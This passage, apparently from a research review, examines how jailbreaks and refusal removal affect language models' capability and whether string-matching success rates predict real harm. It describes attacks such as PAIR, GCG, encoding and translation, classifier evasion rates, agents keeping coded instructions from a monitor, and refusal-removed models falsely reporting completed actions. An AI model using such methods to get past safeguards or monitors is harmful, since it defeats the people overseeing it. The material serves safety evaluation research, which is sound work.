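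Some jailbreaks scored much higher than this tendency would predict. An attacker who picked the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on the three ordinary models.

### Maths problems about bombs

Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions, using 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from the WMDP test and 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K set. In some experiments they instructed a model not to answer questions on the subject, and in others they trained it on examples of refusals. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the maths problems when given the instruction.

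They also used a model's existing safety training. They had GPT-4o reword maths problems so that the same sums involved bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these. Strange wording might confuse a model even without a jailbreak, so they prepared matching problems about unicorns and magic potions for comparison.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92% across the eight jailbreaks tested. The most damaging was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target responds. Llama 3.1 70B solves 93.9% of the school maths problems without a jailbreak, and PAIR reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. The simplest attack, which only cancelled the instruction to refuse, caused no loss. The losses therefore came from the jailbreaks rather than from the refusals.

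Nikolić and colleagues found no apparent correlation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack called TAP both got answers more than 99% of the time, while jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. Without such a correlation, the attack with the highest success rate may be far from the most useful. Suppose a model can answer every question correctly. If attack A gets answers to 90% of the questions but reduces accuracy by 80%, it yields correct answers to 18% of them. If attack B gets answers to 50% with no loss of accuracy, it yields correct answers to 50%.

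Under most attacks, the more capable Llama 3.1 405B lost about as large a share of its accuracy as the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Harder problems didn't increase the loss either. Under the PAIR attack, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition maths, and even more on school maths.

PAIR's result is surprising because Souly and colleagues had identified it as one of the few really effective jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible if PAIR's answers are specific and convincing but often wrong, since StrongREJECT measures the first two qualities and a maths test measures only correctness. Rewriting can also change a number or drop a condition, which ruins a maths problem but might leave a loosely worded harmful request more or less intact. Such changes can't easily explain the whole result, because TAP also caused a large drop in maths accuracy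 even though the researchers had told its rewriting model to keep the core of the question.

### Smaller losses in newer models

A year later, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic got a very different result with newer models. They put harmless questions from five biology and science benchmarks through 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced outside testers who had been attacking Anthropic's real safeguards. For each jailbreak, and for the questions without one, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

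Their measure differs slightly from the formula above because they divide by all the questions, not just those the model answered. In the example with 100 questions, a drop from 80 right answers to 30 would count as a loss of 62.5% instead of 25%. Any refusals would therefore make their losses look larger.

The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the average relative loss across all five benchmarks, calculated from the published accuracies.

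| Model | GPQA Diamond, no jailbreak | GPQA Diamond, average of 28 jailbreaks | Average relative loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.1 at maximum thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers.

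One benchmark accounts for most of that last figure. On CloningScenarios, which tests the planning of DNA-cloning experiments, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of about 25%. Over the other four benchmarks it lost only 3.5% on average, and nothing on one of them. CloningScenarios probably has only 33 questions, since all its baseline accuracies are multiples of 1/33, so 97.0% would mean 32 correct answers. The prompt behind the 97.0% score told the model to decode the question first, although there was nothing to decode. Luck may therefore have inflated the baseline, though the jailbroken scores had the benefit of the same ten tries.

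Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the question, so the model has to decode it before it can answer. In a sample of transcripts, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that relied on role-play or planted instructions reduced Haiku 4.5's performance considerably, but reduced every later model's by less than 10%.

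The average over 28 jailbreaks also overstates how much accuracy a skilled attacker would lose. Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's safety classifiers, which check requests and answers separately from the model. The strongest attack in the study got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier, depending on the model. It reduced accuracy by less than 5% on each of the three protected models, and by 2% on Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Some elaborate codes also got through more than half the time, but an attacker who could choose would have no reason to use them, because they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

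### Reasoning, long inputs and agents

Jailbreaks reduce performance more on questions that need reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark requires by comparing models' accuracy with and without reasoning. Reasoning added 1 percentage point on the biology part of WMDP, which mostly tests recall, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. The average loss from jailbreaks across all the models was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers treat the pattern as suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in subject and length.

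Length could partly explain the loss of accuracy. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to a question usually reduced accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69). On CloningScenarios, the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens, about seven times as many as on any other benchmark, because the questions are already long and encoding them makes them much longer. This may be why even Opus 4.6 lost so much accuracy there.

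Losses were much larger in a preliminary test with agents. The agent had to complete 30 open-ended biology tasks by searching, calling tools and delegating work to other agents. It ran on a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse, so refusals can't explain a low score. Without a jailbreak it scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks cut this by 40% on average, to about 35%, compared with cuts of 8% to 15% for the ordinary version on the question-and-answer benchmarks. Individual jailbreaks reduced the agent's score by between 1.7% and 75.6%.

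It is hard to know how much of the 40% would remain against a serious attacker. When the researchers gave the agent coded instructions, it decoded them once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could easily flag. They then told it to stay in code throughout, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the code. A monitor would still have caught it, and staying in code more often might have hurt its performance even more. On the other hand, the attack that had barely reduced performance on ordinary questions did badly here because its added text overrode the agent's instructions. Zhu and colleagues expect that an attacker could adapt it.

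### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found that more capable models lose just as much capability when jailbroken as less capable ones, while Zhu and colleagues found that they lose far less. The most likely reason is that the two studies tested models that hardly overlap in capability. On WMDP's biology questions without a jailbreak, the largest model Nikolić and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 82.8%, and the weakest model Zhu and colleagues tested, Haiku 4.5, scored 82.2%. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the lack of a trend among the Llama models is weak evidence about a model like Opus 4.6.

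The attacks differed too. Every jailbreak in the Anthropic study inserts the question into a fixed template or encodes it by a fixed rule, so a model that can read the result still gets the whole question. PAIR and TAP, which were not in that study, rewrite the question. If the rewriting leaves out a number, a model cannot recover it, even if it is capable enough to learn to decode a cipher. If this is right, the jailbreak tax of rewriting attacks should stay high even for the newest models. Running PAIR on them would be a fairly easy way to test this.

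The question format also makes the gap look wider than it is. A school maths problem requires a number, so a thoroughly confused model scores close to zero. All five benchmarks in the Anthropic study are multiple choice, so a model can still score points by guessing. Jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's score on WMDP from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. Guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores raises the relative loss to 47%.

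None of this explains why the jailbreak tax didn't fall between the smallest and the largest Llama. They scored 69.5% and 82.8% on WMDP, a bigger difference than the one between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Perhaps the ability to see through a jailbreak appears only above some level of general capability, or comes from how Anthropic trains its models. Zhu and colleagues expect their trend to hold for other model families and call for replications, but none seems to have appeared.

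### Open-weight models with their refusals removed

The nearest evidence from other families concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. An attacker can remove such a model's refusals by modifying the model itself rather than crafting an input. As with input-based jailbreaks, the question is whether a model that has stopped refusing is as capable as before.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals of Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. One method was to train them on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards, a language-model judge typically scored the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models' answers, and the loss was smaller in larger models. This matches the trend in the Claude models, but Nikolić and colleagues found no trend in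 the Llama 3 family.

Training on harmful answers hardly changed the models' accuracy on WMDP. Multiple-choice questions can therefore miss a loss that is obvious in written answers. If the same is true of the Anthropic results, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 might lose more than 7.7% when it has to write out a procedure. A second method, which removes the internal signal that triggers refusal, had no material effect on either measure.

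In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of removing refusals from two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three raised harmful compliance close to the maximum on a five-point scale. Their effects on five general benchmarks, averaged here, varied far more.

| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9% | 68.8% |
| Refusal signal edited out | 59.3% | 69.2% |
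| Rewarded for harmful answers | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Trained to imitate harmful answers | 56.5% | 50.6% |

The Llama model trained to imitate harmful answers lost more than a quarter of its benchmark accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini still rated its answers to AdvBench requests 4.9 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. That score evidently reflects the model's compliance much more than its capability. The models rewarded for harmful answers kept most of their accuracy, but their output included false reports of completing actions they had no means of taking and invented facts about things that don't exist. An attacker who can't check the answers might be worse off with such a model than with one that responds "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

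### What one match is worth

The formula for the tax can be turned round to give the accuracy an attacker can expect from a successful jailbreak:

$$U = B\,(1 - \text{tax}).$$

Both factors have grown in the Claude models. On GPQA Diamond, $B$ rose from 64.6% for Haiku 4.5 to 92.4% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, a factor of 1.4. The share of that accuracy that survived an average jailbreak rose from 61% to 94%, a factor of about 1.6. Together they raised the accuracy of jailbroken answers from 39.1% to 87.3%, so the same jailbreaks yielded more than twice as many right answers. An attack success rate would not show this growth, because a response without a refusal phrase counts as one success whichever model wrote it.

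Dombrowski and colleagues try to account for capability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on WMDP. The smallest Llama 3 model answers about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest about 85%. If each complied with 95% of dangerous biology requests after losing its refusals, the products would be 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models rarely comply, so their products stay below 0.05 and hardly change with size. A developer who tested only the original models would therefore not see that larger models are more dangerous once their refusals are removed.

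The product is a rough guide because its two numbers are measured on different questions. A model may answer WMDP's harmless questions correctly but give wrong answers to the dangerous requests it complies with, which would make the product too high. The studies of jailbreaks have a similar weakness, since Zhu and colleagues also assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. A model might comply with a harmful request but leave out the most useful part of the answer, and there is no reason to expect this on an exam question. Correct answers to test questions also don't establish that a model provides uplift.

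The same success rate probably represents quite different amounts of harm in a study of a 2023 model and a study of a 2026 model. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to count on jailbreaks making it less capable, unless they have tested that model with the attacks and tasks in question. Companies rarely publish evidence against an argument that would have helped their own case, which is some reason to take the advice seriously. For now, jailbreaks seem to reduce a model's capability most on long agentic tasks, but that finding rests on 30 tasks and on attacks that nobody had yet properly adapted to agents.

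## Whether string matching passes the surrogate tests

A match may indicate little harm on a weak model and a lot on a strong one, but most jailbreak papers use attack success rates (ASRs) only to compare attacks or defences on the same models. This requires only that attacks with higher match rates also do more harm, which is the last of the four premises linking a match to harm. Testing this premise requires a set of attacks scored both by string matching and by a measure closer to harm. Nguyen and colleagues published such scores in October 2026, but their second measure is a language model's assessment of the answers, not uplift. Agreement between the two measures would therefore not prove that string matching predicts harm, but disagreement would count against it.

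### Eight attacks on three models

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on small versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using the same 50 AdvBench requests for each. They also sent the requests unchanged. One attack translates the request into languages with little training data, one wraps it in nested stories (DeepInception), one puts sample answers to other harmful requests before it, and one adds persuasive arguments. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for an effective input, while PAIR and "rewriting" repeatedly reword the request.

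The researchers scored the results with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a larger Qwen3 judge using the StrongREJECT instructions. A score above 0.5 from the Qwen3 judge counted as a success. Each pair in the table gives the percentage success rate by phrase matching, then by the Qwen3 judge.

| Attack | Responses considered per request | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
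| Translation | 4 | 92 / 2 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 0 |
| DeepInception | 1 | 48 / 30 | 78 / 32 | 72 / 50 |
| Sample answers | 1 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 44 | 2 / 2 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 26 / 22 | 92 / 100 | 68 / 36 |
| PAIR | 3 | 88 / 8 | 96 / 34 | 90 / 20 |
| GCG | 1 | 34 / 18 | 90 / 34 | 74 / 28 |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 4 / 0 | 100 / 64 | 86 / 46 |
| Rewriting | 5 | 66 / 0 | 98 / 64 | 100 / 4 |
| No attack | 1 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 24 | 8 / 0 |

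Averaged over the three models, translation ranks first of the eight attacks by phrase matching, at 96.0%, but last by the judge's scores, at 2.7%. Persuasion ranks first by the judge's scores, at 52.7%, but seventh by phrase matching. Someone who used phrase matching to choose an attack for safety testing would have picked translation, which produced almost no usable answers.

### Identical matches, different answers

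Prentice's criterion of full mediation requires that cases with the same surrogate value have the same chance of the true outcome, whatever the treatment. The Vicuna results test this directly, because both translation and AutoDAN passed the phrase search on all 50 requests. The judge accepted an answer to 3 of the requests after translation and to 32 after AutoDAN, although it could pick the best of four responses per request for translation and had only one for AutoDAN. If the judge's verdict stands in for harm, string matching fails the criterion.

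The phrase search made the opposite error with persuasion on Vicuna. The judge accepted at least one response to each of the 50 requests, but the phrase search passed only 46 requests. All five responses to each of the other four contained a listed phrase.

The judge's scores may be too high. It gave full marks to the best answer for all 50 requests, which would be remarkable for a small model from 2023. Its instructions were to choose the higher score when unsure, and the same Qwen3 model had written the persuasive versions of the requests. If the scores are too high, string matching undercounts less than it appears to.

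### More matches, fewer usable answers

Translation on Vicuna also looks like a case of the surrogate paradox. Compared with sending the requests unchanged, it raised the success rate measured by phrase matching (the surrogate) from 30% to 100%, but lowered the rate measured by the judge (the outcome) from 24% to 6%, or from 12 requests to 3.

The paradox also requires that matches and usable answers normally occur together. Nguyen and colleagues published only totals, so nobody can check this request by request, but it is very likely true for the unchanged requests because the judge gives a plain refusal a score of zero. The paradox probably arises because translation both gets past the refusal and leads the model to treat translation as the task.

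This is one case among the eight attacks on Vicuna, and it rests on 50 requests. The paradox couldn't appear in the other two models because the judge accepted none of their answers to the unchanged requests, so the rate couldn't fall any further. The translation attack also machine-translated the answers back into English, which may have made a few good ones worse.

### The trial-level correlation

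Each of the 24 combinations of attack and model can serve as a trial to test whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. The effect on the surrogate is the phrase-matching rate with the attack minus the rate without it, and the effect on the outcome is the same difference in the judge's rate. Persuasion on Vicuna, for example, raises the phrase-matching rate by 62 percentage points and the judge's rate by 76, while translation raises the phrase-matching rate by 70 and lowers the judge's rate by 18.

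The correlations below are this reference's own calculation from the published rates.

| Combinations included | Correlation $r$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 21, without translation | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 8 on Llama 2 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8 on Vicuna | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 8 on Qwen3 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Differences in phrase-matching effects account for about 2% of the variation in the judge's effects. Leaving out translation raises the figure only to 11%. Within each model, where most papers make their comparisons, the correlation between the two effects is close to zero.

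If the 24 combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from −0.28 to 0.51. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care would call this surrogate invalid, because the whole interval lies below 0.70. The surrogate threshold effect, also calculated here, is about 290 percentage points. An attack would have to raise the phrase-matching rate by that much before one could predict, with a 95% interval, that it also raises the judge's rate. Without translation, the threshold is about 120 points, which is still impossible to reach because a rate can rise by at most 100 points.

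The 24 combinations are not independent, because they come from only eight attacks and three models. All the effects on one model also share a baseline, so the true interval is wider. The attacks had different numbers of attempts, and the unchanged requests had only one. Random error from using 50 requests matters much less, since correcting for it leaves $R^2$ at about 0.02.

The largest source of uncertainty is the judge, which is itself a surrogate that nobody has validated on these responses. If the trained classifier replaces the judge as the outcome, the correlation for phrase matching rises to 0.60 and $R^2$ to 0.36. But the effects measured by the classifier and by the judge have a correlation of −0.35, so neither is good evidence that the other is valid.

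The judge seems better than the classifier. The classifier counted 40 successes for translation on Vicuna, but 31 of the 50 responses only translated the request back into English, so at least 21 of the 40 must be false. Souly and colleagues also found that phrase matching failed to rank 17 attacks usefully against human ratings, which suggests that the weak correlation isn't due only to this judge.

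These results all concern refusal phrases. No comparable set of results seems to exist for exact target strings, so the trial-level test has not yet been done for exact matching.

### What the number of attempts changes

The unequal numbers of attempts make ASRs estimate different quantities, each of which is reasonable to measure. If $p$ is the chance that a single response to a request succeeds, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With one attempt, the ASR estimates the share of responses that succeed. With several hundred, almost any request with $p$ above 1% counts as a success, so the ASR estimates the share of requests for which at least a small fraction of responses succeed.

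Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that directly compared two jailbreak methods on a version of Llama 2, reporting success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392, while GCG had one response. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance per response succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

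They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the model's choices became more random. This can happen because the average can stay the same while success rates across requests become more even. Suppose one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does. The average is 20%, and 49 attempts at each will almost certainly produce a success on only the first. If both succeed 20% of the time, the average is the same, but 49 attempts at each will almost certainly produce at least one success on both.

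Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses will count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts, even if no response succeeds. When they gave Llama 2 unchanged requests, all three measures showed a success rate of 0% with one response per request. With a hundred responses per request, the rate rose to 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the judge. Some of the rise was real, because the model did sometimes answer, but phrase matching exaggerated it most.

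Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, rewriting beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%, according to the judge, when rewriting could generate up to 25 responses and DeepInception only one. When each could generate at most five, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. Rewriting was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

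Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes small random changes to the request did worse than a rival on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They model the spread of $p$ across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If $\mathrm{ASR}_n$ is the measured rate after $n$ attempts, the predicted rate after a larger number $N$ is

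$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests are very hard to break. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, the formula predicts about 84% within 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The method makes the cost of an attack visible, but it extrapolates the judge's errors along with the real successes.

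Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, repeated the judging and counted an attack on a request as successful only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict but did not change the ranking of the attacks. When they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, the ten verdicts always agreed and the drop disappeared. Removing the randomness makes a result repeatable but not necessarily correct, because the judge can make the same mistake each time.

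### When people optimise the match

A surrogate can predict an outcome well until people start selecting for the surrogate. Attackers do this whenever they optimize a prompt to produce a target string. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence about real target openings. They ran GCG 800 times against four models released between 2023 and 2024, aiming for the usual "Sure, here is" opening. They labelled every response by hand and counted an attack as a success only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic.

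About 90% of the attacks failed on every model. Attacks with a lower target loss led to fewer explicit refusals, as intended, but to more incomplete and unrealistic answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. It remained high even when the researchers inserted the target string at the start of the response themselves, which guarantees a match. They call this "objective hacking" because a response that begins with the target string but gives nothing useful satisfies the objective as well as a harmful one does.

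Choosing better target openings for each model raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%, so the right opening can be a useful target for an attack. But Zhu, Amos and colleagues also report that none of the responses contained materially harmful information unavailable on the wider internet. If so, the higher success rate gave attackers little or no uplift.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports that GCG raised the phrase-matching rate on Llama 2 from 39% to 76%, while two trained classifiers detected no harmful answers before or after the attack. The smallest target model, a version of Gemma 3, became incoherent under a related attack and scored 100% by phrase matching.

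Defenders can also optimise the match. A developer who wants a low phrase-matching rate only has to train the model to include an apology, even if harmful content follows. Replacing the phrase search with a trained classifier doesn't fully solve this. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that adding a refusal sentence to the start of a harmful response can flip a safety classifier's verdict to harmless. The likely cause is the training data. One widely used dataset has no responses to harmful prompts that both refuse and do harm, and such responses make up 0.26% of another. A classifier can therefore learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety, just as the phrase list does.

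A defence can also worsen a model's phrase-matching score while making the model safer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow instead of simply complying or refusing. The training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is. If asked how car thieves work, such a model may give a broad overview without an apology, which a phrase search counts as a successful attack.

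In a controlled comparison, a model trained this way was safer than a refusal-trained model on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. A company that chose between the two models by their phrase-matching rates could easily pick the less safe one.

### Objections to the medical comparison

The medical tests assume that future treatments will resemble past ones. Attackers give a good reason to doubt this for jailbreak defences, because they study a new defence and look for a way round it, whereas high blood pressure doesn't adapt to a new drug. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, whose papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences against prompt injection had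 held a fixed set of attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but the adapted attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time.

The link between string matches and harm may change with each new attack, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to validate a metric once and use it for years. An old correlation would then deserve less trust, but a metric with no measured correlation would deserve even less. The practical answer is to include adaptive attacks in the validation and to repeat it. Nasr and colleagues also had to check by hand that their successful attacks weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring, so adaptive attacks increase the need for a sound measure of success.

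Another objection is that security researchers often need only one success. A single input that gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous weapon proves that the safeguards can fail, without any need for a correlation across attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt testing that looks for such "existence proofs" from their criticism of ASRs.

The objection is right about what one harmful response proves, but someone has to read the response to know that it is harmful. A string match only indicates which responses to read. One success also doesn't show that attack A is better than attack B, or that a defence has halved the risk. Similarly, in medicine, a single report of a severe side effect can be enough to raise an alarm about a drug but can't establish how often the side effect occurs.

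The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the worst harms are too rare to measure. Nobody can run a trial that counts bioterrorist attacks, but researchers can measure the steps that lead to such harm, as Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did with novices. They can then combine the results with other estimates in a risk model like that of Clymer and colleagues. The combined figure depends on assumptions, but researchers can state and criticise each one separately.

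The rarity of jailbreak harm is not a good reason to leave a surrogate permanently untested. A developer that has to decide quickly can reasonably use an unproven jailbreak metric, provided that somebody later runs the equivalent of the confirmatory trial that the FDA requires after approving a cancer drug early.

### A study that could validate a jailbreak metric

Such a trial needs a model that refuses and tasks that are safe for people to complete. Nikolić and colleagues got both by teaching models to refuse harmless questions. A validation study could teach a model to refuse harmless practical tasks that require skills similar to an attacker's, such as finding a flaw planted in a test computer system or planning an experiment with harmless cells. Participants would then need a jailbreak to get the model's help. Because the refusal would be artificial, the researchers should also check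 that the attacks work similarly well against the model's ordinary safety training.

Each attack would be the equivalent of one clinical trial, so the study would need many attacks, say 40. The researchers would define the class of attacks in advance, because Schultzberg shows that pooling different kinds can create a correlation that holds within none of them. They would also sample the settings of each attack, since Maple and colleagues note that many attacks are families of attacks and that a published ASR may describe only one member. Some of the 40 should come from experts who have studied the model's defences. Each attack and the unchanged requests would get the same number of attempts.

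The researchers would save every response and score each one with every metric, including exact, prefix and refusal-phrase matching, classifiers and harm-graded scores. They would have to fix the target strings for exact and prefix matching before the attacks begin. Experts who don't know which attack produced each response would check a sample for correctness, including responses that the metrics rejected.

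They would need enough of these labels to estimate a judge's errors for each attack. Schultzberg gives an example in which a change raises the true share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. If the judge correctly identifies 90% of the good outputs before the change and 87% after it, the measured share falls by 0.25 percentage points. Adding more test cases would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

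Participants would work on the tasks under randomly assigned conditions: with the model under one of the 40 attacks, with the refusing model and no attack, with the same model before it learned to refuse, or with the internet alone. Software could apply the attack so that the result doesn't depend on a participant's skill at jailbreaking. The internet-only condition could follow the trial by Hong and colleagues, who blocked access to language models on the devices and the network, and let participants read discussion forums but not post questions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds that staff have to watch participants directly during laboratory work to collect data and keep them safe.

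Testing these 43 conditions with 100 attempts each would take 430 people, if each person did ten short tasks, each under a different condition. With a completion rate of about 30%, the standard error for each condition would be roughly 4.6 percentage points. If the attacks' true effects had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 83% of the variance in the measured effects would come from real differences between attacks. The remaining noise would be small enough to correct for, but attempts by the same person are not independent, so the study would need somewhat more participants.

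The number of attacks limits the precision of $R^2$ more than measurement error does. Even with perfect measurements, an $R^2$ of 0.5 from 40 attacks would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.70. It might be better to spend the same money on more attacks with fewer attempts each.

The researchers should define the exact comparison before they start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity the study estimates. Here, the effect of an attack could be the change in the share of people who finish within a set time, compared with the refusing model. The internet-only condition would show how much of that change is uplift over other tools.

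*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It also proposes that government AI safety institutes keep confidential registers of study plans, since a public plan could reveal dangerous methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that AI company employees who take part in these tests may be more technically skilled than many of the people who pose a threat.

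For each metric, the researchers would estimate $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ and the surrogate threshold effect, then leave out one attack at a time and try to predict its effect on task completion from its score. They would publish in advance how accurate the predictions must be for a metric to pass. Afterwards they would repeat the trial with randomly selected new attacks and models, including some for which the metric shows no danger.

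Before anyone recruits participants, the saved responses allow a much cheaper test of whether a metric predicts which attacks produce correct answers. If it doesn't, there is little point in paying 430 people to find out whether it predicts what they can do with those answers. Based on the evidence from Nguyen and colleagues, refusal-phrase matching would probably fail this test. Exact matching has not yet had a real test and would need to start with this one.
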